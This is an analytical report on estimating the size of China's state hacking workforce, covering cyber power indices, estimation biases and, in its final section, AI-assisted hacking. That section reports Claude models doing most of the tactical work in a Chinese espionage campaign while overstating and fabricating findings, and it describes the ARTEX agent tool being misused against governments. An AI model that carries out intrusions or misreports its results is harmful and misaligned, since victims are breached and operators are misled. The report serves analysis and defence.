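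Finally, Chinese networks are often harder to break into than American ones. Ferren points out in *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat* that China filters traffic at its border, imposes security rules on network operators and increasingly uses its own technology. Many American networks are old and poorly defended. An American operator may need months to get into one network in China, while a Chinese operator of similar skill gets into several in the United States.

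### Should the United States enlarge its force?

The Pentagon has decided not to match China's numbers. CYBERCOM 2.0, the plan it unveiled in November 2025, gives Cyber Command more control over how the armed forces recruit, train and keep cyber staff. Sutton described the aim to Breaking Defense as "quality over quantity". Rudd also wants quality to outweigh quantity, but he told the Senate that his forces, though ready, were "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment".

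Bacon thinks that the command is "underfunded and undermanned". Montgomery wants both more people and better ones, but now thinks that the better ones are scarcer. He told the FDD event that he had said for years that there were too few people, until somebody from the NSA told him that the numbers were closer to sufficient than he had implied and that the real shortage was of "masters", the most highly qualified operators. Erica Lonergan of Columbia University, who wrote two reports with Montgomery on a separate cyber service, told Breaking Defense that America would never beat China on numbers. She doubted that the Pentagon could produce enough masters quickly.

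Montgomery and Stiefel's commission proposed a new service, the Cyber Force, in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would start with about 20,000 full-time troops, 3,500 to 5,000 members of the National Guard and 6,000 civilians. That is roughly twice the staff now aligned with Cyber Command, but not necessarily twice as many hackers, because the Cyber Force would also defend networks and would draw on people the existing services already employ. Stiefel said the money was also already in the budget. The Congressional Research Service cites higher estimates, of up to $20 billion a year to run such a service.

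That month, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 14 to 13 against a version of the idea, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Cyber Force With No Enlisted?* reported. Supporters can try again. A similar proposal for a space service failed in 2017 and succeeded two years later.

Analysts also disagree about what a larger American force would achieve. Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026), in *Operationalizing a Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States*, want the government to answer state-backed intrusions into critical infrastructure with offensive campaigns, and to expand the National Guard's cyber units and a civilian reserve to support them. Ferren disputes this kind of argument. He argues that China would recover faster than American operators could disrupt it, because dozens of contractors remain when one is exposed. He also thinks Beijing values its intrusions too highly to give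 them up under threat of retaliation in cyberspace. CNAS's *The Cost of Silence on China's Cyber Aggression* (2025) is less dismissive of deterrence, but argues that secret operations will not influence Xi Jinping unless the American president also warns him publicly.

The ten-to-one ratio is weak support for either side. If it applied to the 5,113 people in the Cyber Mission Force, matching China would take another 46,000 people. At $140,000 each, they would add $6.4 billion a year, nearly doubling the Pentagon's spending on cyberspace operations. If Ferren is right that access to Chinese networks is scarce, many of the new staff would have little to do on those networks. The case for a moderate increase is stronger when it starts from particular jobs that Cyber Command cannot fill, such as those for the masters Montgomery says are in short supply. A few hundred more masters might let the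 force do more, though the ratio would hardly change.

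## National cyber power indices and how they rank China

Staff numbers and budgets leave out much of what a country can do with computer networks. Some researchers therefore use a composite index, which combines many measurements into one score for each country. The best known, from Harvard's Belfer Center, ranked China second to the United States in both 2020 and 2022.

Two other indices, neither of which measured offensive hacking, ranked China much lower. The Economist Intelligence Unit and Booz Allen Hamilton's *Cyber Power Index* (2011) scored 19 large economies, mainly on their resources and laws, and put Britain first. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, also put Britain first in 2018, in an index based on governments' assessments of their own domestic security. Voo, Hemani and colleagues' *National Cyber Power Index 2020* (2020), the first edition of the Belfer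 index, reprints both top tens, and China appears in neither.

### How the method can change the winner

Indicators come in different units, so the makers of an index first have to put them on one scale. A common method is min-max scaling, which gives the lowest country 0, the highest 1 and the others a score in proportion:

score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

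They then average the scores, sometimes giving certain indicators more weight. Here is an example with invented figures.

| Country | Cyber staff | Security companies | Computers free of malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 16 | 75% |
| B | 10,000 | 20 | 90% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 60% |

A scores 1 for staff and B scores 0.2, because 10,000 is a fifth of the way from 0 to 50,000. A scores 0.8 for companies and 0.5 for clean computers, and B scores 1 for both. With equal weights, A comes first by a small margin, but any one of three reasonable changes would put B ahead.

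| Method | A | B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max scaling, equal weights | 0.77 | 0.73 | A |
| Half of the weight on clean computers, a quarter on each of the others | 0.70 | 0.80 | B |
| 1 point for first place on an indicator, 0.5 for second, 0 for third | 0.67 | 0.83 | B |
| B's staff number missing and estimated at 20,000 | 0.77 | 0.80 | B |

The third row counts only the order of the countries, so A loses the advantage of having five times as many staff as B. In the last row, B keeps its staff number secret, so the researchers use a figure from a country they consider similar. A country with a wide lead would keep its rank under most changes like these, so a rank is hard to interpret without the scores.

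### How the Belfer index works

The 2020 edition assesses 30 countries on seven objectives that governments pursue by cyber means. These are monitoring domestic groups, defending national networks, controlling information, collecting foreign intelligence, building domestic industry, destroying or disabling an adversary's infrastructure, and shaping international rules and technical standards. Hacking is central to the foreign intelligence and destruction objectives, and the industry objective includes stealing trade secrets.

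For each objective, Voo and colleagues calculated two scores. The capability score is an average of min-max scores, drawn from 27 indicators that include malware infection rates, patents, online shopping and the number of leading technology companies. Some indicators count towards several objectives. The intent score measures how determined a government seems to be to pursue the objective, using 32 indicators taken mainly from official documents, together with evidence of past attacks. The authors then multiplied the two scores and added up the results:

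cyber power = sum, over all objectives, of capability × intent

If a country has a capability of 60 out of 100 and an intent of 0.8 for an objective, it gets 48 for that objective. If its intent is 0.4, it gets 24. The authors reason that a government won't make full use of an ability it has little interest in using.

The United States came first overall and China second, followed by Britain and Russia. China had the highest average intent, 80.3 out of 100, compared with 76.7 for the United States. The United States led overall because of its capability, which ranked first in five of the seven objectives. The index shows overall scores only on a chart, but it describes a "significant gap in capability" between the two countries in most areas.

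### What moved in 2022

The second edition, Voo, Hemani and Cassidy's *National Cyber Power Index 2022* (2022), uses 29 capability indicators and adds making money through cyber operations as an eighth objective. The United States and China kept the top two places, but some of their ranks for individual objectives changed greatly.

| Rank | US, 2020 | China, 2020 | US, 2022 | China, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
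| Overall | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Intent, all objectives | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Capability: offence (destroying or disabling infrastructure) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Capability: foreign intelligence | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Capability: defence | 7 | 1 | 1 | 29 |
| Capability: domestic surveillance | 1 | 4 | 19 | 1 |

China's defences can't have gone from the best in the group to nearly the worst in two years. The 2022 edition comments on several other countries' movements but not on China's fall, which a change of indicators probably explains in part. The 2020 edition treated fast internet connections and a good supply of skilled workers as signs of strong defence. The 2022 edition dropped both and added a measure of how well the public understands cybersecurity. It also took its count of surveillance companies from a new source, which may have contributed to the lower American result for surveillance.

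Vietnam rose from 20th to 8th overall because its intent rank rose from 16th to 3rd, while its capability rank barely changed. Russia overtook Britain, largely because more Russian operations had become public. According to the report, a lower rank does not mean that a country has become weaker, since the index is relative and depends on what information is available.

### What enters the offence scores

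Governments keep their best offensive tools secret, so the index has to use indirect measures. In 2020 the offence indicators included the number of attacks that others had publicly attributed to the country, its published military cyber doctrine and the age of its cyber command. A command more than five years old received full marks, regardless of what it had achieved. High-tech exports also seem to have counted, on the theory that a country could harm an adversary by cutting off supplies.

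These stand-ins produce some odd results. In 2022 Brazil ranked 9th for offensive capability, ahead of Britain (16th) and Israel (23rd), an order few specialists would agree with. The 2020 edition calls Israel's low overall position an anomaly and suggests that secrecy may explain it. Israel nonetheless fell from 11th overall to 19th in the next edition.

A country's score can also rise when an attack is publicly attributed to it. For five of the seven objectives in 2020, including offence and foreign intelligence, half of the intent score depended on attributed attacks, and a single attack earned all of that half. A government with half marks for its documents and no attributed attacks would have an intent score of 0.25. If another country then publicly blamed it for one attack, its intent score would rise to 0.75 and its score for that objective would triple, although its hackers were no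 better than before. The number of attributed attacks also raises the capability score for the same five objectives, which is multiplied by the intent score.

The index relies on the argument that a country known to have carried out one operation has probably carried out others like it. That is a sensible guess, but the method can't distinguish a country whose hackers are never caught from one that has no hackers. This problem is greatest for the objective added in 2022, whose capability score came entirely from known attacks for financial gain. Only China, North Korea, Vietnam and Iran scored above zero. Russia scored zero, despite the ransomware groups based there, because the index did not count criminals' ties to the state.

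Experts who reviewed the first edition objected that a crude attack counted as much as a sophisticated one. Voo and colleagues acknowledged this weakness but said they could not fix it with public data. They added that even an attack's complexity would not reliably show a country's ability, because hackers use only as much complexity as the job requires. For the second edition, they added a database of more serious incidents.

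It is hard to tell whether all this makes China's score too high or too low. The authors say that attributed attacks partly explain China's first place for intent. But China officially opposes all cyberattacks, so it earns few points for openness. In 2020 Spain ranked third for its intent to collect foreign intelligence, while China ranked tenth. Spain ranked so high because its military and intelligence agencies had declared this aim and others had attributed operations to it, so the measure partly ranks governments by their candour. The 2022 edition lists China among the countries that the authors suspect of hiding their capabilities, and it acknowledges that such countries will rank too low.

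### The case for a broad index

Voo and colleagues' index measures what they call comprehensiveness, meaning how many national objectives a country can pursue by cyber means. Offence is only one of those objectives, so the index is not a ranking of hackers. They think the usual idea of cyber power, as the ability to destroy an enemy's systems, is too narrow. A government that could attack power stations but not protect its own, for example, would have a serious weakness.

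There is good reason to build a broad index, but it is a poor measure of state hacking because it gives China credit for watching its own population. Limits on internet freedom raise a country's scores for surveillance and information control. The same mixing of domestic control with foreign hacking inflates some headcounts.

The 2020 index also includes two checks on its method. Giving the capabilities equal weights did not substantially change the ranking. The other check compared min-max scaling with another technique where the data allowed it. The United States and China also stayed in the top two after the indicators changed in 2022, so the weighting probably doesn't explain their places. But these checks can't show whether the indicators were the right ones, such as whether attributed attacks are a good measure of offensive skill. Schneier (2020), in *Ranking National Cyber Power*,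 welcomed the attempt but wrote that people should argue about the criteria and the method, which seems fair.

### Why the IISS put China in the second tier

*Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021), from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, assesses 15 countries mainly by expert judgement, without numerical scores. It uses seven categories: strategy, command, intelligence, dependence on digital technology, security and resilience, global leadership, and offensive capability. The United States was alone in the first tier because it had world-leading strengths in every category, according to TelecomTV's *New report says China and Russia are not the cyber superpowers*. China was in the second tier, with Russia, Britain, Australia, Canada, France and Israel.

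China's position mainly reflected weaknesses in its defences and had little to do with the number or skill of its hackers. Breaking Defense's *US ‘Retains Clear Superiority’ In Cyber; China Rising* (2021) quotes the IISS's view that China's core defences were weak compared with America's and that its policies for protecting critical infrastructure were at an early stage. Free Malaysia Today's *China’s cyber power at least 10 years behind the US* (2021) reports the IISS's suggestion that Beijing's concern with politically subversive content may have distracted it from securing the networks that carry such content.

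The IISS also considered China's analysis of cyber intelligence "less mature" than that of the United States and its closest allies, because ideology and the party leaders' political goals shaped it. If that is right, China may steal a great deal of information but use it poorly. More operators would not help, and might make the problem worse by giving analysts more files to read.

The "10 years" in the headline refers to China's cyber power as a whole, not its hacking alone. A country can have excellent hackers and badly defended power stations. The IISS also called China the country best placed to join the United States in the first tier, because of its growing digital industry. In a commentary the following month, the Carnegie Endowment (2021) noted the relief in the headlines and warned against underestimating China.

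Expert judgement can take better account of capabilities a country hasn't shown than Belfer's formula can. The IISS concluded that American offensive capability was probably the most developed in the world, even though its full potential was "largely undemonstrated". A method that counts known attacks would miss much of that potential. But readers can't recalculate a judgement with different weights, and they have to trust that the experts didn't rate countries more highly just because they knew them better.

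The IISS's "second tier" and Belfer's "second place" for China are closer than they sound. Both put the United States first, and the 2020 Belfer index also reported a significant gap between it and China. The two disagreed sharply about China's defences, but Belfer's 2022 edition reached a view similar to the IISS's. The question is not settled, since Ferren considers Chinese networks harder to break into than American ones.

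Both rankings predate the PLA's 2024 reorganisation and describe the countries as they were in the early 2020s. IISS (2022) later studied China's military doctrine and its online campaigns against political opponents abroad, but did not rank countries again. S&P Global (2022) described the Belfer index as biennial, so there may be an edition later than 2022 with a more current ranking.

### Why a rank can't confirm a headcount

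Using China's high rank to support the large estimates of its hacking workforce would be partly circular, because the number of military cyber staff is one of Belfer's capability indicators. Belfer's researchers collected those numbers from media reports, academic work and other public sources, and said in 2020 that they had low confidence in their accuracy. In 2022 they had to estimate the number for nine countries. These did not include China, so its score presumably rests on a publicly reported figure like those in earlier sections.

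Min-max scaling makes the result depend heavily on which figures the researchers choose. Suppose they counted 60,000 staff for China and the smallest force in the index was close to zero. If they counted only the 6,200 people in the US Cyber Mission Force, the United States would score about 0.1 on staff and China would score 1. If they used the Pentagon's total of 60,763 instead, the United States would score 1 and China 0.99.

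The staff score also cannot exceed 1, so if China already had the largest force and doubled it from 60,000 to 120,000, its score would not change. The American score would fall from about 0.1 to 0.05, but China would probably still rank second overall because staff is one of more than two dozen indicators.

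## Why estimates run too high or too low

Nearly everyone who publishes a figure for Chinese hacking has an interest that can push the estimate up or down. The FBI gave its ratio of fifty to one at budget hearings, security companies sell protection against the hackers they count, and the Chinese government denies the hacking. Separately, counts of groups and incidents are too low because some hacking goes undetected.

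### Budgets, contracts and the missile gap

In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, Brito and Watkins (2011) argued that Americans were exaggerating cyber threats in general. They called this threat inflation, a term from political science for attempts by elites to create more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify". In their account, agencies gain larger budgets, contractors more sales and politicians jobs for their districts, while each taxpayer pays too little to object. When the Air Force was choosing a base for Cyber Command in 2008, communities in 18 states competed for an estimated 10,000 jobs, and Bossier, Louisiana, built an $11 million "cyber fortress".

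Their main historical parallel is the run-up to the 2003 Iraq War, but another of their examples, the missile gap, is more like estimating a headcount. Around 1960, the Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union had between 500 and 1,000 long-range missiles, while the CIA estimated 50. The higher figure strengthened the Air Force's case for taking money from the Army and Navy to build its own missiles. At the peak of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Soviets had fewer than 100, so even the Air Force's lowest estimate was more than five times the actual number.

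The Air Force's mistake was discovered partly because another agency had made its own estimate and partly because satellites can photograph missile sites. The FBI's ratio is harder to check, because no other agency has published a competing estimate and photographs of an office don't show who works there.

Officials can also inflate a threat by counting something trivial. In December 2008, a commission at the think tank CSIS reported that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Four months later, a department official put the number at 360 million. Even an unskilled hacker can probe a computer, which Brito and Watkins compare to trying a doorknob to see whether the door is locked.

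*Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepts the comparison to rattling doorknobs but adds that anyone whose doorknob rattles thousands of times a day lives in a bad neighbourhood. It also concedes that defence contractors flocked to cybersecurity for the money. But researchers had been discussing the problem long before the contractors arrived, and companies can profit from a threat whether or not it is real.

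This answer is sound and applies to headcounts too. An agency's interest in a high number is a reason to ask for its evidence, but it doesn't show that the number is wrong, or by how much.

Some alarming claims were wrong. In May 2008 the magazine National Journal reported, citing government officials and security experts, that Chinese hackers may have triggered blackouts in Florida and the Northeast (quoted in Granneman, *The Chinese Internet threat*). But an American and Canadian task force had found in 2004 that malicious software played no part in the Northeast's 2003 blackout. According to Brito and Watkins, the causes included overgrown trees that touched power lines.

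### Patriots, rivals and unread files

In June 2008 a US congressman said that hackers in China had broken into four of his government computers. In *The Truth About Chinese Hackers*, Schneier (2008) responded that the truth was "a lot more complicated" than a coordinated government campaign. A later version of the essay, *Chinese Cyberattacks*, describes the hackers as mostly young, patriotic men who wanted fame and money and did not seem to work for the government. Schneier thought the government knew their leaders, looked the other way, and probably bought their best work and recruited some of them. If he was right, an analyst who blamed the state for every attack from China would have counted many volunteers as state hackers.

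But Schneier guessed that the Pentagon saw only a small percentage of Chinese hacking. He also thought the lack of central control made the problem worse, because hackers who answered to nobody would take more risks. His essay therefore supports a low estimate of state hackers and a high estimate of Chinese hacking as a whole. The essay describes 2008, though, and several of the red hackers Benincasa studied now run contractors or have worked for front companies, so fewer of them would count as volunteers today.

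Lindsay (2015) argued in *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity* that China's military hackers could not carry out their own doctrine, and that more experienced American operators could exploit weaknesses in China's networks. His policy brief on the article, *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat* (2015), describes two problems inside the Chinese system that outsiders tend to overlook.

Estimates that treat theft as loss may run too high because stolen data is hard to use. Lindsay argued that China struggled to gain a competitive advantage even from foreign data it had obtained legally, let alone from petabytes of stolen files. The difficulty was greatest for the most advanced products, such as fighter aircraft. FDD's *Assessing the China-Russia Threat Nexus in Technology and Information Warfare* (2026) cites estimates that Chinese theft of intellectual property and trade secrets costs the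 United States $400 billion to $600 billion a year. If a Chinese company steals a design worth $1 billion to its owner but can't build the product, the owner may lose very few sales.

The other problem is rivalry. Lindsay described the party-state as fragmented and "notoriously competitive", which made it hard for the military, the police and regulators to coordinate. A decade later, SpyCast (2026) introduced a new book on Chinese cyberespionage, by the former British government hacker Ahana Datta Fasel, as an account of competition and betrayal among hackers, companies and the state. Attacks by several groups on the same foreign ministry may look coordinated to an outsider, but several bureaus may have wanted the same files.

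Lindsay challenges the inference that a large number of hackers means a large amount of power. Neither argument is a reason to lower the headcount, because an analyst who can't make sense of a stolen file still counts as staff, and bureaus that duplicate each other's work need more hackers in total.

### Intruders that nobody had counted

Lindsay also wrote in 2015 that there was "little evidence of skill or subtlety" in China's military cyber operations. On 24 May 2023 Microsoft announced that it had detected a Chinese state group, Volt Typhoon, in critical infrastructure in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. *Securing U.S. Infrastructure Amid Volt Typhoon Threat* (Brennan, Falsone and Lemieux, 2023) dates the campaign to 2021. But Fortune (2024) reported that in February 2024 the United States and its four closest intelligence allies warned that the group had been active for at least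 five years. That puts its start in early 2019 or before.

A researcher who tried in 2022, or even in late 2023, to count the Chinese groups active in 2019 would have missed Volt Typhoon. About five years after 2019, the known total for that year rose by one, and it may rise again.

Salt Typhoon broke into major American telecommunications networks. CISAC's *China Is Winning the Cyberwar* dates the first intrusions to up to three years before its publication. The hackers copied conversations and could track the movements of intelligence officers and police across the country. According to War on the Rocks, they reportedly accessed the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance.

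These cases are strong evidence that counts of known operations run low, but weaker evidence that staff estimates do. A team can spend months getting into a network, but after that one operator may only need to check occasionally that the access still works. An intrusion that lasts five years could therefore take less work than five that last a year each.

Volt Typhoon also doesn't fully refute Lindsay. He argued that a disruptive attack on infrastructure takes careful testing and detailed intelligence, and entering a power company's network is only an early step. Dataminr, which sells early warnings of threats, still considers the group a cause for concern but describes its actual impacts as "essentially non-existent to date". That description deserves some weight because it does not help Dataminr's sales.

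The discovery is more awkward for Brito and Watkins, who criticised Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's 2010 book *Cyber War* for claiming, without public evidence, that China had planted "logic bombs", programs that hackers can trigger later to cause damage, in American infrastructure. Clarke and Knake had also suggested that attackers were hiding their best capabilities. The allies' warning describes hackers preparing for "disruptive or destructive" attacks in a crisis, though it does not establish that China planted logic bombs. The lack of public evidence in 2010 turned out to be a poor guide to what China would do over the next decade.

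Officials sometimes also have reasons to play a threat down, since the agencies responsible for removing hackers would like to report success. The Record reports that American officials called Volt Typhoon a failure for China because exposure had forced the hackers "back to the drawing board". But *Cyber Redlines and China* (Vish, May 2026) says the group was still positioning itself in power grids, water plants and transport systems.

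### What Lindsay has written since

In *Age of Deception*, Lindsay (2025) still considers popular ideas about cyber warfare "profoundly misleading". He argues that success in hacking depends less on sophisticated technology than on political context. The complexity that helps attackers hide also gives defenders chances to deceive them, so attackers do not simply dominate. Healey (2026), reviewing the book in *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*, quotes Lindsay as giving China much of the credit for the "professional state of the art in cybersecurity today". Lindsay presumably means that years of Chinese intrusions forced defenders to improve.

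Healey mainly objects that Lindsay treats all of cybersecurity as a contest of deception and overlooks other factors, especially vulnerable software. He also criticises Lindsay for ignoring quantity. He thinks American operations focus on quality, while nearly everyone else depends on quantity. One of Lindsay's four main cases is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment. Healey compares relying on it to studying the world's car industry through Rolls-Royce. If Healey is right, the number of hackers matters more for China than Lindsay's theory allows. But he agrees with Lindsay about operations against well-defended targets, where extra operators would probably add little.

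In *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, the Air Force officer Stephen Hoover makes a different criticism of Lindsay's *Age of Deception*: it relies mainly on public sources. These are incomplete because many victims keep attacks quiet to protect their reputations, and governments keep their own operations secret. Any count by outsiders has the same limits.

### How detection bias works

An intrusion enters a public count only if somebody monitors the victim's network, notices the hackers, links them to China and publishes the case. The table follows 1,000 invented intrusions through these steps. The chance of passing each step is the same everywhere, except that Western security companies monitor half the victims in North America and Europe and a tenth of those elsewhere.

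| Step | North America and Europe | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions that took place | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| A Western company monitors the victim | 200 | 60 | 260 |
| It notices the hackers (50%) | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| It connects them with China (60%) | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| It publishes the case (50%) | 30 | 9 | 39 |

The public count is 39, about 4 percent of the real number. North America and Europe account for 77 percent of the public count but only 40 percent of the actual hacking. Even if the amount of hacking stayed the same, the count would rise to 48 if the companies monitored twice as many of the victims outside those regions, or fall to about 20 if the hackers became twice as hard to notice.

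ReliaQuest's *The Data Chase* describes an intrusion that passed all of these steps. In February 2025 the company investigated an attack on a customer, an American defence technology firm, and attributed it to a Chinese group with "medium-high confidence". A company with a stricter rule for attribution might have left the case out. If the victim had been a foreign ministry without a security contract, the public might never have heard of the attack.

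The regional bias may be smaller in practice than in the table. The American company CrowdStrike placed 66 percent of Chinese activity in 2022 in Asia, about 25 percent in Europe and North America and 9 percent elsewhere, according to a breakdown reproduced by the Republic of Agora (2025). Western companies evidently detect a lot of Chinese hacking in Asia. But if CrowdStrike monitored a smaller proportion of victims there than in the West, Asia's real share was higher than 66 percent.

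Better detection can make hacking appear to increase when it hasn't. Healey reports that victims discovered 31 percent of incidents within 30 days in 2018 and 61.6 percent in 2025. If hackers carried out 100 intrusions on one day in each year, a count made 30 days later would include 31 in 2018 and about 62 in 2025, so hacking would appear to have doubled. These percentages leave out intrusions that nobody ever discovered. Many of the incidents probably involved criminals, who often reveal themselves by demanding a ransom, so the figures may overstate how quickly victims discover spies.

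The count of known operations can also fall because hackers become harder to detect. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission concluded in 2022 that Chinese operations had become stealthier. The cases that do become public will tend to be the clumsier ones, which may be one reason Lindsay saw so little subtlety in 2015.

Undetected hacking is a good reason to treat a public count of incidents as a minimum, but it doesn't justify any particular higher number. In the example, an analyst can work out that 39 must be multiplied by about 26 only because the table includes the real total. Without that total, a multiplier of 5 or 100 would be just as easy to defend.

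### China's denials and counter-accusations

The Chinese government has an interest in low estimates. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *China's Expanding Cyber Playbook*, from 2013 China mostly just denied accusations, but it began issuing its own reports after other governments blamed it for Volt Typhoon in 2023.

Chinese officials and state media have also long accused the United States of hypocrisy. Lindsay quotes the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, as calling America "a thief crying 'stop thief'". The documents that Edward Snowden leaked are good evidence for part of this charge, because they showed that the United States spies on Chinese networks. The National Interest's *Will China and America Clash in Cyberspace?* quotes the director of China's national computer emergency centre as saying "We have mountains of data" with which to accuse the United States,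 but that using it would not help. Outsiders can't check this secret data or the FBI's.

In 2024 another Chinese government body, the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, claimed that American intelligence agencies had made up Volt Typhoon's link to the Chinese state to get money from Congress. It argued that the hackers were more likely a ransomware gang called Dark Power, because some of the same internet addresses appeared in reports on both. Sheng (2024), a researcher at the University of Hong Kong, describes the affair in *Volt Typhoon Cyber Threats* as a significant turn in a relationship already full of distrust.

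Shared addresses are weak evidence, as the QTFY case showed. The alleged motive, wanting a larger budget, is real, and Brito and Watkins describe it. But it would not explain why Microsoft, a private company, also attributed the group to the Chinese state.

None of these replies includes a headcount for China's hackers, so they can't correct the high foreign estimates. American spying on China is also irrelevant to how many hackers China employs.

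### A test for any figure

A reader can test any of these figures with five questions. The table applies them to a claim in Popular Science's *Hackers* (2009) that the threat from China came from "hundreds of thousands of everyday civilians".

| Question | Answer for this figure |
|---|---|
| Who counted? | One man, apparently Scott Henderson, who had followed Chinese hacker groups for years |
| What did they count? | Civilians, who need not have worked for the state |
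| When? | By April 2009 |
| From what evidence? | Probably the groups' websites, where members may have done no more than register |
| Could the number have come out lower? | Perhaps, but the magazine would then have had a weaker story |

An estimate is easier to trust if the people who made it used a method that could have produced a low number, and if they would have published that number. The CIA was free to report only 50 Soviet missiles because it was not asking for money to build its own. For a count of incidents, it is more useful to ask whether the number could have been higher, since undetected intrusions are never counted.

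## What AI-assisted hacking does to headcounts

A headcount indicates capacity only if each person does a roughly known amount of work. That assumption was already weak, because one good exploit could reach thousands of servers. It became much weaker in 2025 and 2026, when hackers working for China handed large parts of their intrusions to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans the steps and runs the tools itself.

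### The campaign that ran on Claude

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) was the first detailed account. It was published by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, which would be about one in six of the targets if a handful means five.

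An operator entered a target, and software the group had written divided the attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude, which mostly used free security-testing tools. People made a few decisions during the attack.

| Part of the intrusion | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Chose them |
| Studying the target | Mapped several networks at once | Very little |
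| Getting in | Found flaws and wrote code to exploit them | Approved the attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected and tested stolen credentials | Approved their use |
| Taking data | Extracted files and sorted them by likely intelligence value | Approved what to take and keep |
| Writing finished intelligence | Not reported | Not reported |

The group may have required some of these approvals to keep control, not because Claude could not continue alone. A group less worried about mistakes could remove them.

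Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours working through a database, and the person spent 5 to 20 minutes. The person accounted for about 3 to 5 percent of the time in these examples, so the rest of the human effort must have gone into other tasks, such as setting up the campaign.

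The operators' tasks probably included checking Claude's work, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries.

There are good reasons to be cautious about Anthropic's account. The company named no victims and published no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other researchers could use to check its account. It also sells AI for defence and concludes that defenders should use more of it. But it had little to gain commercially from reporting that spies had used its product and that the product had fabricated results.

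The figure of 80 to 90 percent is harder to accept as a measure of labour. Anthropic based it on the speed, number and pattern of requests, and at the peak Claude made several requests per second. Much of that activity may have been work no human operator would have bothered to do. Anthropic also does not say how many people were in the group, so the case does not show how many hackers Claude replaced.

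### ARTEX and the breaches of late 2026

The group in Anthropic's case had to build its own software to direct the model. By the summer of 2026, anyone could download such software. Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer, released ARTEX in July as a tool for authorised security tests. It has no language model of its own, so users connect it to one, such as Claude, OpenAI's GPT or DeepSeek, give it a goal in ordinary words and let its agents attack. Li removed the code on 8 October after hackers misused it, but copies and a commercial version remained available.

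In an alert on 13 November, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI said that hackers had used ARTEX since at least August and that some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. One campaign took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, hackers compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers. Microsoft linked the ConnectWise attack to Chinese state-backed hackers, according to Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026).

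The most serious cases involve the American government. On 4 December The New York Times reported that US officials believed hackers tied to China had most likely used ARTEX to breach several federal networks. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the officials had become more confident about China's role in the breach of an intelligence system used by the CIA and other spy agencies. Some officials and experts also thought that China-linked hackers had probably hit the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database of criminal records used by police across the country.

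It was unclear how significant the breaches were. Faisal (2026) adds in *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Breach CIA and FBI Systems, NYT Reports* that the intelligence system was unclassified and that none of the agencies had publicly confirmed who was responsible. A spokesman for China's embassy rejected the allegations. The attribution therefore rests on officials who spoke to a newspaper, which is weaker evidence than an indictment or a joint advisory. The officials thought AI had most likely let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession, but did not estimate how many people took part.

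Official advisories support the broader claim that hackers are using such tools against governments. ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026) reports that the American cybersecurity agency CISA responded to "numerous incidents" at federal, state and local bodies, and lists ARTEX and four similar programs. On 5 December the FBI warned of a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks" and published 102 internet addresses connected with them. It did not say how many incidents there had been, and ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. ARTEX is also easy to suspect because its first alert coincided with outages at Microsoft, American banks and the aviation authority, but Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence connecting them.

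Other states use the same tools. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the program, including China's Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon and North Korea's Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet. North Korea's hackers also use AI for work that once required people with good English. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) describes more than 100 documents that Onyx Sleet made to trick specific targets, including dozens produced within minutes. APT40's front companies once hired language graduates for similar preparation. Microsoft still considers the North Korean operations human-directed.

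The number of ARTEX copies is a poor guide to the number of hackers. Researchers had found more than 1,600 exposed control consoles by early November, and a separate count from June to late November totaled 8,427. About 90 percent of those 8,427 first appeared after Li had withdrawn the code. Some consoles belong to researchers and security testers, one person can run several, and neither count includes consoles behind a firewall.

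### Fivefold, tenfold or hardly at all

Suppose AI takes over a share *a* of the labour in each intrusion. The operator still does the rest, 1 − *a*, so in the same working hours one operator can handle at most this many times as many intrusions:

gain = 1 ÷ (1 − *a*)

The gain is fivefold if AI does 80 percent of the labour, tenfold at 90 percent and twentyfold at 95 percent. Anthropic's range of 80 to 90 percent therefore leaves the gain uncertain by a factor of two, even if every other assumption holds.

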